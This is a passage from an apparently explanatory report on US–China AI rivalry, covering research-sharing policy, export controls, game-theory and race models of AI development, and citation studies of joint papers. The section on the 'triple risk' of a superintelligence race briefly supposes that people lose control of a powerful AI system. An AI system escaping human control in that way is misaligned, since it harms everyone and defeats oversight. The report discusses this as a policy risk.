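A more fundamental reply is that a rival's larger gain matters only if it gives the rival power over the other country. If a joint project on influenza saves 10,000 American lives and 50,000 Chinese ones, Americans are not worse off because China gained more. The weight *k* that a government puts on its rival's extra gain should therefore be close to zero for influenza and high for a new way to attack power grids. Graylin reasons similarly when he proposes limiting export controls to military uses and to threats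 such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

But many AI methods, such as collision avoidance in delivery drones, have military uses too. A country that grows richer through science can also afford a larger army, though this takes longer and is harder to trace to any one project. Graylin answers that software advantages don't last, and puts the gap between American and Chinese models at two to three months, while 80,000 Hours estimates six and a half. He concedes that export controls might give the United States more time in a war.

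Refusing to share also has drawbacks. In USCNPM's *Winners Can't Take All in AI*, Meicen Sun, an information scientist at the University of Illinois, argues that a country that tries to take a larger share of the gains will shrink the total. Sun worked with American and Chinese scientists on a cryptographic system for screening orders of hazardous DNA, which could help prevent biological attacks on either country. Refusing to share may also do little to slow the rival. In 2023 an analysis in Nature found that China had overtaken the United States in the most highly cited papers, several years after joint work began to decline. China might have advanced even faster with more exchange, but its progress clearly did not depend on it.

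### Chinese advocacy and Chinese restrictions

Chinese official media make much the same case. People's Daily's *Making AI new frontier for China-U.S. cooperation* urges both countries to "move past zero-sum thinking" and says AI thrives on cross-border work. Most of its examples are commercial, such as a joint project between Nvidia and the Chinese computer maker Lenovo. Global Times' opinion article *Shenzhen showcases vast potential for China-US cooperation in AI* is more cautious. It recommends cooperation on managing risks and on uses such as healthcare, but predicts that the two countries will keep competing in chips and advanced models.

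China itself is less open than this advocacy suggests. Besides the data law and the travel warnings to AI researchers, the China Association for Science and Technology withdrew funding for scientists to attend NeurIPS in 2026 after the conference announced a ban on institutions under US sanctions. The organisers reversed the ban within four days and apologised, but The Wire China reports that the association still refuses to count papers from that year's conference when it assesses scientists' work. The government's 2016–2020 five-year plan had a separate section on international scientific cooperation, and the two plans since then do not, although the Quincy Institute cautions against concluding that cooperation no longer matters to Beijing.

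Roach still favours collaboration, although he has met these limits himself. He attended the China Development Forum, an annual conference in Beijing, for 25 years in a row. After he criticised Chinese policy, the organisers first told him he could come but not speak, and in 2026 they did not let him attend.

American scientists have long complained of uneven access to Chinese visas, field sites and instruments. If, in the original example, the American side shares all its results but the Chinese side shares only 20 of the 60 that are new to the Americans, China ends up with 160 results and the United States with 120. Both still gain, but China gains three times as much. Simon and Wagner would therefore refuse any project that did not give American researchers access in proportion to what they contributed.

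## The case for cooperating in some areas and restricting others

The access condition is one rule in Simon and Wagner's plan for selective cooperation, which would keep most scientific exchange open while restricting a defined set of sensitive areas. People who favour this policy agree that both countries have gained from exchange and that some research would help the Chinese army, so they reject any single rule for all research.

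### Why one rule does not suit every project

The military risk of joint research varies with the subject, from little for a study of earthquakes to a great deal for a study of missile guidance. It also depends on the partner, since a children's hospital is less likely to pass results to an army than a university that designs weapons. The kind of knowledge shared matters too, since a partner learns less from a published paper than from months of working together.

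Suppose American researchers propose ten joint projects with Chinese colleagues. Eight would each benefit the United States by 1 unit, and the other two would each harm it by 6 units because the results would end up in weapons. Allowing all ten gives 8 − 12 = −4, banning all ten gives 0, and allowing only the eight beneficial ones gives 8.

Selective cooperation works only if reviewers can tell harmful projects from good ones. If they let one harmful project through, the total falls to 2. If they also refuse three good ones, it falls to −1, which is worse than a ban.

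Joint research has already become more selective, even without an agreed list. Simon and Wagner compared the subjects of US–China papers over ten years. Papers on genetics and disease rose by 78% and those on seismic imaging by 42%, while papers on advanced uses of neural networks and on wireless communication each fell by 54%. But papers on a technique for cleaning water, which has no obvious military use, also fell, by 46%. Changes in scientific fashion probably explain some of these falls. Joint papers on topic modelling, an older way of sorting texts by subject, fell by half while language models were replacing it.

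### A small yard and three lists

The Biden administration called its version "small yard, high fence", meaning strong protection for a small number of technologies it considered critical. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, explains his reasoning in The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026). He believed that China was determined to overtake the United States, but that the two countries would have to live alongside each other however the competition turned out, so he wanted to leave room for cooperation where their interests overlapped.

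Sullivan credits the first Trump administration with an early example: stopping China from obtaining the Dutch company ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the circuits of the most advanced chips. These machines suit strict controls because they are huge, few in number and made by one company. Research is harder to restrict. Simon and Wagner's plan, which they call "smart openness", would sort it into three lists that government agencies update every year.

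| List | Rule | Examples | Examples in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Allowed by default | Earthquakes, climate, much of biomedicine | AI ethics |
| Amber | Allowed with safeguards | Advanced composite materials with defence uses | General optimisation algorithms |
| Red | Banned | Hypersonics, advanced cryptography, the newest chipmaking methods | Military targeting |

Before starting work, researchers would register their project in a secure database, listing everyone involved, their employers, the funding and the expected results. Green projects would get automatic approval, and a panel of experts would examine amber ones. A project could not draw its grant money without a registration number. Amber projects might have to keep their code in a monitored computing system, and reviewers would have about two weeks to check each paper for sensitive details before publication.

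Under the plan, officials would measure reciprocity by quantities such as hours on an instrument, the size of shared datasets or days of fieldwork. A lasting imbalance would automatically pause the project. American, Chinese and neutral experts would settle disputes over inventions, using written statements of who had contributed what. Honest paperwork mistakes would lead to administrative penalties, and only serious, deliberate diversion of technology would lead to prosecution.

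The United States could introduce the lists and the database by itself. But the arbitration would need Chinese consent, and American scientists would get equal access only if Chinese institutions granted it. The 2024 agreement, on which Simon and Wagner build, promises only "best efforts" to let researchers in. Simon and Wagner would also classify the database to keep spies from using it, but that would make it hard for university staff across the country to use it daily.

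China also has a selective policy, which the Quincy Institute's *China’s Evolving Strategy for International Science and Technology Cooperation* calls "secure openness". Its two latest five-year plans call for both self-reliance and open scientific cooperation. In April 2026 Xi encouraged international work on basic research, climate, energy and health, most of which would also be on the American green list of fields open to cooperation. The two governments may therefore disagree more about which country should depend on the other than about what to share.

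In *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, McFaul, a former US ambassador to Russia, argues that China's dependence on the world economy gives its leaders more to lose by invading Taiwan, and that this is another reason not to cut every tie. He would limit Chinese acquisition of technology that threatens American security but keep some contact between the two countries' AI researchers.

### Restricting access while asking for cooperation

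AI safety is one of the areas supporters of this policy most want to keep open. In *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, Castro (2025) asks whether a failure in one country would harm the other. A faulty self-driving car in Shenzhen endangers people there, whereas a model that helps someone design a biological weapon endangers everybody. Castro, who works at an American technology think tank, proposes that the two countries share research on detecting such dangers and that each write its own laws.

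Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict Chinese access to their models and call for cooperation with China on safety. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its ban on use from China to companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by Chinese entities, as Chhabra told the Senate. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its restrictions.

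In his September 2026 essay on pacing AI development, Amodei proposed three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. He also backed restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against the theft of models, and measures against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

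Export controls and cooperation with China would both give American companies more time to work on safety. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, in a passage that Bauschard (2026) discusses at length in *The Race to What?*. If American companies are six months ahead, they can spend up to six months on safety before Chinese companies catch up. Export controls would lengthen that lead. An agreement with China would allow even more time, because neither side would have to worry about being overtaken. In November, Amodei (2026) restated his position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* as coordinating with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

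China has little reason to accept an agreement that keeps it behind. In KPBS's report on the essay, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what safety cooperation would look like while the United States restricts China's computing power. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects Beijing to refuse any deal that makes it permanently second, and would use the threat of throttling trade to get both countries to slow down. But this threat works only if the United States is willing to hold back once China agrees, and a government that wants the largest possible lead for its own sake can't promise to do so.

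Bauschard adds that a very large American lead might make China more dangerous, because its leaders could act before that lead became permanent. He still thinks the United States should keep up with China, but wants advocates of a lead to say which abilities matter.

Chinese state media doubt the companies' motives. China Daily described the call for a slowdown as an attempt to blunt China's progress, win favourable policies and keep investors enthusiastic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. The newspaper still supported cooperation where neither country can manage the consequences alone. The companies do stand to gain from limits on their Chinese competitors, so their arguments deserve careful checking. But refusing to sell someone a model is consistent with telling them how to test one for dangerous behaviour.

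OpenAI has put more emphasis on international institutions. In May 2026, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, supported creating a global AI body led by the United States with China as a member, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S*. He compared the proposed body to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets safety standards for nuclear energy.

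In September OpenAI proposed shared standards for evaluating models and reporting incidents (*Building standards for the next phase of AI*). It wanted to use existing networks that include India, Japan, Britain and several other countries. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* does not list China among them. Just before the proposal, American and Chinese officials had discussed warning each other about AI incidents (Curi 2026, *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*). Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, called communication between the two countries a "starting place" (Capelouto 2026, *OpenAI exec is ‘cautiously optimistic’ about the US working with China*).

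Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a similar balance in a speech on 10 November 2026. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the United States and China would keep competing in AI but should work together to reduce risks and avoid misunderstandings. The two governments planned to exchange methods for testing advanced models and to alert each other directly about serious incidents. On trade, he said the aim was to "de-risk, not to decouple". Trump and Xi were due to advance the AI dialogue in Shenzhen, around a summit on 18 and 19 November. The American rule restricting China's remote use of advanced chips took effect on 19 November, during the summit.

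### A joint paper on image recognition

Suppose a computer scientist in Ohio wants to write a paper with a group at a Chinese engineering university that also does research for the army. Their idea for recognising objects in blurred photographs could help doctors read poor scans, or help a drone identify vehicles through dust.

Some joint image-analysis projects are easy to classify. A project that uses overhead photographs of tanks should be restricted. Few people would object to analyzing X-rays with a civilian hospital. Funding can also determine whether a collaboration is allowed, because the Department of Energy bars researchers it funds from working with certain Chinese institutions.

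Now suppose the photographs show ordinary street scenes, no rule bars the university, and both sides will publish the method and the code. Under Simon and Wagner's plan, the project would probably be rated amber. A panel might approve it on condition that the group used only public photographs, kept unfinished code on a monitored system, and submitted the paper for review.

A supporter would point out that the Chinese army can read the paper whoever writes it. Much image recognition research, including the residual network, is already public, so one more paper adds little. The American would also learn how good the Chinese group is. An opponent might cite Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra, who says in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that it is safe to assume the army will use any civilian technology that helps it. The Chinese group would also gain practical knowledge that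 wasn't in the paper. It could pass this directly to military colleagues, and monitoring the code wouldn't prevent that.

They disagree mostly about what the American's participation adds. If the Chinese group would have finished in 18 months alone but takes six months with her help, the Chinese army gets the method a year sooner, and so does everyone else, including the American army. Someone who expects a war over Taiwan soon may still refuse to collaborate, because the Chinese group's extra know-how could matter in the meantime. Someone who thinks war is unlikely, or the improvement trivial, will probably accept.

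Choosing a civilian university as a partner would make it harder for know-how gained in the laboratory to reach the Chinese army, but the army could still read the published method. A rule about partners therefore makes more sense for long projects in a shared laboratory than for a short collaboration by email that ends in a public paper.

### Whether the list can stay short

Critics of selective cooperation object that lists of restrictions tend to grow. According to Simon and Wagner, American officials came to treat materials science, robotics and algorithms as sensitive after years of regarding them as ordinary research. The Department of Energy's list of barred Chinese institutions has also grown. Officials have an incentive to add entries because they may take the blame for approving a project that contributes to a weapon, but rarely for refusing one that would have cured a disease.

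In the late 1940s, President Truman's National Security Council recommended only a small category of export controls on China, partly to avoid pushing it towards the Soviet Union. Gray's *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America* describes how the United States then restricted trade with China more severely than trade with the Soviet Union during the Korean War. China had entered that war against the United States, so the case is better evidence that control lists grow when countries fight than that they always grow on their own.

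A list of restricted technologies can also grow because people find ways around it. The United States restricted chipmaking machines, then advanced chips, and then remote access to those chips once Chinese developers could rent the ones they were barred from buying. Someone who supported the original restriction could reasonably support the later ones, even though the list now covers more.

Simon and Wagner propose an annual review that can remove restrictions as well as add them. It would include science agencies and universities alongside the security agencies, so that some participants had a reason to argue for openness. This is sensible, but it would not change the incentives of the officials who make the final decision. Giving every restriction an expiry date would help more, because officials would have to justify renewing it. Restrictions can loosen, as American licensing did for certain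 chips in January 2026.

### Whether anyone can fence off the dangerous parts of AI

The other main objection is specific to AI. A lithography machine has one use, but the same language model can explain a disease, write a program and look for weaknesses in a power company's software. An improvement in how it learns may make it better at all three. Chhabra sees "a pretty straight line" from the cloud and security services that Chinese companies sell to their government to the most advanced AI models. If he's right, an amber list for AI methods would include nearly the whole field.

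A government can restrict particular uses and materials instead of general methods. For example, it can allow a paper on image recognition to be published and still forbid sharing pictures of military vehicles, the results of weapons tests or undisclosed software flaws. This protects the most obviously dangerous information, but it can't stop an army from adapting a general method with its own data.

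Amodei proposes controlling chips and access to models. Officials can count chips, and a company can close an account, but nobody can take back a published idea. This makes chip controls easier to enforce than a list of forbidden research topics, but no better at separating military from civilian work. A data centre that trains a model for cyberattacks can also train one to find new medicines, so US controls meant to prevent cyberattacks may also deprive a Chinese hospital of the medical model.

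## Does one country's gain in AI have to be the other's loss?

If American chip controls leave a Chinese hospital without a better diagnostic model, its patients lose and no American patient gains. In a strictly zero-sum contest, every loss is the other side's gain, so the claim that AI is zero-sum is false if taken literally. People who make it usually mean something narrower. They may think the most important gains, above all in military power, come at the other country's expense, or that a government should judge every gain by its effect on the balance between the two countries.

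### Three games the two countries could be playing

Game theorists describe a conflict by listing what each side gets from every combination of choices. Suppose the United States and China can each either race or hold back by developing AI carefully within agreed limits. The table gives invented payoffs for three games, with the American payoff first.

| Choices | Zero-sum game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
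|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Only the United States races | 3, −3 | 4, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Only China races | −3, 3 | 0, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Both race | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

In the zero-sum game, the United States does better by racing, whatever China does. It gets 3 instead of 0 if China holds back, and 0 instead of −3 if China races. China faces the same choice, so both race. They have nothing to negotiate about, because any agreement that helped one would hurt the other by the same amount.

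Racing is also the better choice for each country in the prisoner's dilemma, but if both race, they get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get if both held back. Both would benefit from an agreement to hold back, but each would have a reason to break it. The agreement will last only if each can check on the other and expects to lose something by cheating, such as the benefits of future cooperation.

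The stag hunt comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. If China holds back, the United States does best by holding back too, because its payoff is 4 instead of 3. If China races, the United States does best by racing. Both countries holding back and both racing are stable outcomes, and which one they reach depends on trust. With these payoffs, the United States should hold back if it thinks China is more than 75% likely to do the same.

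Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, argue that competition in AI is less like a race than a stag hunt, a game in which the players gain most by cooperating. They compare a race to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards a cliff and the first to swerve loses. They say AI is different because a model is non-rival, meaning that one person's use does not prevent another's, although its owner can shut users out. In their view, the rewards for cooperating are the commercial benefit of AI and the avoidance of dangerous mistakes, such as an escalation that starts because one side overestimates the threat from the other.

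Although countries can share a model, whether they are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma depends on what one would gain by racing while the other held back. If a lead brings a few extra months of sales, it is hardly worth giving up cooperation, and the stag hunt fits. The prisoner's dilemma fits better if a lead could bring a decisive strategic advantage, because the temptation to race is then much greater.

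### How much a rival's gain should count

A contest can also become zero-sum because of what governments want. In 1988 the political scientist Joseph Grieco argued that states worry about a partner's larger gains because today's partner may be tomorrow's enemy. His formula puts a weight on the amount by which the partner gains more, as in the opening section's example of a joint research programme. A simpler version puts the weight *k* on the whole of the partner's gain:

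value to the United States = American gain − *k* × Chinese gain

On this scale, a government with *k* = 0 cares only about its own gain, and one with *k* = 1 cares only about its lead. If joint work gives the United States 4 and China 6, it is worth 4 − 6*k* to the United States, which is positive only when *k* is below two-thirds. At *k* = 0.8 the value is −0.8, so the United States should refuse.

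Now suppose cooperation also makes a shared disaster less likely, such as the release of a virus designed with AI, and so cuts each country's expected losses by 10. The gains become 14 and 16. At *k* = 0.8, the value to the United States is 14 − 12.8 = 1.2, so it should accept. It should now accept at any *k* below 0.875, and this limit gets closer to 1 as the shared danger grows.

At *k* = 1, including the averted disaster in the calculation doesn't change the value. It is 4 − 6 = −2 without the disaster and 14 − 16 = −2 with it, because the Americans' avoided loss of 10 cancels the Chinese's avoided loss of 10. A government with a fully zero-sum view must therefore be indifferent to its own country's losses in a disaster that hurts both countries equally. If the United States would lose 10 and China 11, a US government with this view should even prefer that the disaster happen, which hardly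 any official would accept.

Duncan Snidal, another political scientist, argued in 1991 that relative gains matter much less when more than two countries can cooperate. If China could get 5 of its 6 units by working with Germany instead, the United States would get 4 − 6*k* by joining and −5*k* by refusing. Joining is then better at any *k* below 4, which includes a government that cares only about its lead over China (*k* = 1).

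Robert Powell's 1991 model explains why governments might care about relative gains. In it, states want only wealth for themselves, but a rival that gains more can turn the extra wealth into military power and attack. States turn down unequal deals when an attacker would lose little enough in a war to be tempted, but can accept them when it would lose too much. Nuclear weapons would make a war between the United States and China ruinous, which is a reason for a low *k* in most of science. That reason would weaken if AI allowed one side to destroy or block the other's nuclear weapons.

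### A race in which caution costs time

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which developers can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Each of *n* teams has an ability drawn at random between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

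A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* measures enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* to it on average and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*, so the cut brings an expected benefit of *εse*/*μ*. The cost is the extra risk of disaster in cases where the team would have won anyway, which is *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the benefit and the cost are equal:

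*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

If *μ*/(*en*) is 1 or more, they take full precautions. For two teams with *μ* = 1, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own ability | 67% | 56% |
| Both teams' abilities | 67% | 42% |

In a model of an AI race, safety is highest when teams don't know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to compensate, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front. When all teams know all capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the AI has only a 20% chance of working safely.

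But when enmity is low and ability varies little, as in the right-hand column, knowing about the rival as well as oneself is safer than knowing only about oneself. A leader that can see it is well ahead can be more careful.

Scientific exchange can reveal what the other side is able to do, but it can also reduce enmity. Armstrong and his co-authors suggest shared discoveries and joint projects as ways to do this. In the table, exchange that revealed both sides' abilities would cut the risk from 67% to 42% if it also halved enmity, but would not reduce the risk if enmity stayed at 1.

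Even at full enmity, the race isn't zero-sum. When two teams know nothing, each has a one in four chance of ending up with a working AI, but if both took full precautions, each would have a one in two chance. They face a prisoner's dilemma because each would still gain by cutting its own safety a little.

The model is too simple to estimate the real danger because only the first AI matters in it and the teams can't sign or enforce an agreement. It is more useful for showing which changes help. Adding competitors usually raises the risk, which is 80% instead of 50% with five teams that know nothing and have full enmity. Several American companies compete with one another as well as with Chinese ones, so a deal between the two governments would do little for safety unless it also restrained the companies.

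### How large the American lead is

A race for a lasting prize is much closer to zero-sum than a race for a few months' advantage. The United States has only a small lead by one popular measure, the ratings on a website called Arena. People there compare answers from two anonymous models, and their votes produce ratings like those of chess players. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of its annual survey of the field, the AI Index, reports that the best American model's rating was 2.7% higher than the best Chinese model's in March 2026.

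That percentage is hard to interpret because the ratings have no natural zero. The gap is about 40 points, which means voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. In May 2023 the gap was more than 300 points, according to Fortune (2026), so voters would have preferred the American model at least 85% of the time. The AI Index warns that some of a model's success on Arena may come from adapting to the site.

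Harder tests show a larger gap. CAISI's comparison also gave GPT-5.5 a combined score of 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 a score of 800, which on CAISI's scale means the American model had more than ten times the odds of solving a given task. Kimi K3 did better than earlier Chinese models, but British and American government testers found it far behind leading American models at breaking into software. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it scored 32% on a test of exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser, against 76% for the American models. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none. The American lead therefore seems larger in at least one skill with obvious military uses than in answering everyday questions.

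Estimates of how many months Chinese AI models trail American ones have fallen. Britain's AI Security Institute puts leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi guesses that the Moonshot model was about six months behind and adds that "the months are denser now". When AI improves faster, the lead in months can shrink while the lead in what the models can do stays the same or even grows.

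### How long a lead lasts

Law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that rivals copy AI advances too quickly for anyone to win. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. The company said little about how it worked, but the release showed competitors that the approach was worth pursuing, and DeepSeek published R1 four months later. Arbel and Tokson accept that some technological leads last for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines. Those technologies depend on factories and manufacturing experience that a rival can't download.

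Rivals can copy AI methods but not the chips that AI also depends on. Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows that a follower can partly make up for a shortage of chips. The company had about 300 employees and much less computing power than its American rivals. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, thought distillation alone could not explain Kimi K3's results, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. However, Moonshot could rent chips abroad until the United States began requiring licences for large-scale rental in November 2026.

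Since then, imitation has shown signs of getting harder. Zhipu missed its November date for GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, according to sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* in The Business Times. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its computing power abroad.

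VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who expects limits on distillation to affect minor updates first and limits on computing power to affect the next generation of models. Paul Triolo, a consultant, calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese chips can support long training runs at close to the level of leading Western developers.

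This evidence weakens Arbel and Tokson's case. How fast a follower catches up depends partly on its access to the leader's models and chips, and the leader can restrict both. But even in the gloomy forecasts, China stays in the competition, with models that arrive months late.

Arbel and Tokson regard recursive self-improvement as the best case for a lasting lead. But they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to slow it down, giving the follower time to start its own cycle of improvement. That prediction could be wrong, but even a leader whose AI became several times as capable for a few months would have to use that advantage before the follower caught up. Arbel and Tokson see only three ways to make the lead permanent: conquering the rival, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation.

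The atomic bomb is an obvious comparison. The United States built the first one in 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own four years later. Sam Roggeveen's article for the Lowy Institute, *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, quotes the writer Dan Wang, who thinks the United States is no more likely to keep a monopoly on superintelligence than it was on the bomb. Roggeveen replies that during the Second World War it mattered a great deal who got the bomb first, but during the Cold War it mattered much less who came second or third. A brief lead in AI would likewise be worth far more during a war over Taiwan than in peacetime.

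### Two lasting AI powers

Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under Biden, expects neither country to win. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), he forecasts an "asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which each country leads in different parts of AI. American companies would stay ahead in the most capable models and the services built on them. Chinese companies would spread cheaper models around the world and put AI into factories, machines and infrastructure. In an earlier essay, *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre counted five separate races, including one to use AI in national security and another to shape the technology that other countries rely on.

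Kahl made the forecast in January 2026, just after Trump agreed to sell H200 chips to China, and he thought those sales would make the outcome he predicted more likely. China has since avoided buying the chips, and the rental rule has partly closed another route to computing power. Kahl's other reasons still hold. A country well behind in chips can still have a large AI industry. He estimated that American companies controlled about 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10%, yet he saw little difference between their best models for many everyday uses. According to Fortune, the AI Index also found China ahead in installing industrial robots.

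*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 role-playing games in which players acted as governments and technology companies. Teams often reached very powerful AI at about the same time, an outcome the organisers call "winners take all rather than winner takes all". But when one side was about to win, the other often used military force to stop it. These results depend on the game's rules and the organisers' memories, so they are weak evidence about how fast AI will develop, but better evidence that people who think they are losing such a race may not accept defeat.

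### The triple risk of a race to superintelligence

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) takes seriously the possibility that the first country to build AI far more capable than people could dominate the world. It argues that this possibility is a reason not to race, because a race would carry three dangers.

The United States might lose. At most one country can win, and nothing guarantees which.

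The race might also lead to war. Officials can count missiles far more easily than they can measure AI, so both sides could enter a crisis believing they would win. A country that saw its rival's AI improving rapidly might attack before the lead became decisive. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt this, since political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both countries have nuclear weapons. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis.

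People might lose control of a powerful AI system. Developers can build one faster if they spend less time making it safe, and the least cautious of them could cause a disaster for everyone. Both countries would then lose, whichever had been ahead. If a race between them were likely to end this way, it would be closer to a game of chicken than to a zero-sum game. Each country would want the other to stop first, but both would be better off stopping than racing on to disaster.

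Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gives the best reply. He argued in 2024 that the United States should compete hard, partly for the sake of safety. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he says that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". Amodei makes the same argument for using a lead to work on safety. Aschenbrenner also expected the United States to negotiate international rules from a position of strength. If the United States stopped alone, the danger from everyone else's AI would remain. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that knows its position takes more precautions the further ahead it is, which partly supports Aschenbrenner.

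Rendall and colleagues answer that this plan depends on China waiting while the American lead becomes overwhelming, and on an American government that would use the lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would do so. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator take power in the United States.

Aschenbrenner is right that a lead makes caution possible, but a lead doesn't make caution likely. Most people who want to protect the American lead have not said how much of it they would give up for the sake of caution. Measures that lengthen the lead may also increase hostility. In the race model, the leading side chooses a safety level of 0.4 when its lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. If export controls raised the lead to 0.3 and enmity to 0.75, safety would still be 0.4. The case for seeking a larger lead is much stronger if a country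 can get it without making its rival more hostile, for example by protecting its own models from theft.

### Which parts are close to zero-sum

Military competition comes closest to being zero-sum, because a military's strength depends on how it compares with its rivals. If AI lets one country's navy find the other's submarines, the other country loses protection it used to have. Even so, both would benefit from avoiding a war that neither intended.

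Market share is zero-sum because the shares always add up to 100%, but total sales can grow. If a company goes from 80% of a $100 billion market to 60% of a $300 billion market, its sales more than double, from $80 billion to $180 billion. Someone who defines victory as market share, as David Sacks has, would still count this as a defeat. Customers can also switch between models fairly easily, so Arbel and Tokson doubt that an early leader will keep its share.

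For now, factories can't meet the demand for chips, so a processor that goes to a Chinese company is one that an American company can't have. This becomes less true over several years, as factories expand. Restrictions may even help China's chipmakers. The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* quotes the technology analyst Zhang Yi, who thinks the new rules could speed up the adoption of Chinese chips.

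Most of the rest of AI is positive-sum. Both countries can use the same new medicine or the same way of catching a model's mistakes, and neither benefits if the other loses control of a powerful system.

General research methods are harder to classify. Suppose an American university publishes a technique that halves the computing power needed to train a model. Each country can now train twice as much with the chips it has, and the ratio between them stays the same. But China might be able to build a model for finding software flaws a year earlier than it otherwise could. An official who worries about what the Chinese army could do with that model has reason to object to the paper, while one who cares only about the ratio does not.

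## Who gains from joint papers and the movement of researchers?

Officials deciding whether to allow joint research would like to know how much each country learns from it, but nobody can observe that directly. Researchers have instead studied public records of who wrote papers together, how often other scientists cited those papers, and where the authors trained and later worked.

### Whether joint papers are better than others

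AlShebli, Memon and colleagues (2024), in *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, used a database of 5.4 million AI papers and about 363,000 AI scientists, covering 2000 to 2021. They assigned each paper to the country where its last author worked, because the last author usually heads the laboratory. An American-led joint paper therefore has a last author in the United States and at least one co-author in China. They measured a paper's impact by its citations in its first two years.

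Joint papers have more authors on average, and larger teams tend to get more citations regardless of who is in them. AlShebli and colleagues therefore compared each joint paper only with non-joint papers from the same year, with the same number of authors and the same last author's institution. For example, they would compare a five-author Stanford paper from 2018 that had a co-author in Beijing with five-author Stanford papers from that year that had no co-author in China.

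Throughout the period, Chinese-led papers received more citations when they had an American co-author. American-led papers gained no citation advantage from a Chinese co-author in the first decade, but gained a clear one in the last five years of the data. The advantage was larger in AI than in seven other areas of computer science, such as databases and computer security.

These figures don't prove that collaboration improved the papers. Suppose a laboratory has ten ideas, two that will get 30 citations each and eight that will get 10 each. It offers the two best to a well-known partner abroad, who wouldn't be interested in the rest. The joint papers then average 30 citations and the others 10, even if the partner added nothing. Matching papers by year, team size and institution doesn't solve this problem, because all ten can be the same in those respects.

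AlShebli and colleagues also compared joint papers with other papers by the same last author, and the joint papers still did better. Better laboratory heads therefore cannot be the only reason for the advantage. But a laboratory head can choose which projects to share, as in the example.

Joint papers may also get more citations because their authors have colleagues in both countries who hear about the work. The study tested this by removing citations from the lead author's own country, and the advantage remained. But the test kept citations from the partner's country. If an American-led paper found more readers in China because one of its authors worked there, those readers' citations still counted.

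Joint papers were more likely than others to appear at five leading AI conferences. Reviewers at these conferences don't see authors' names, so this is better evidence that the advantage isn't only a matter of audience. But the comparison did not match papers by team size or institution, so stronger teams could explain the result.

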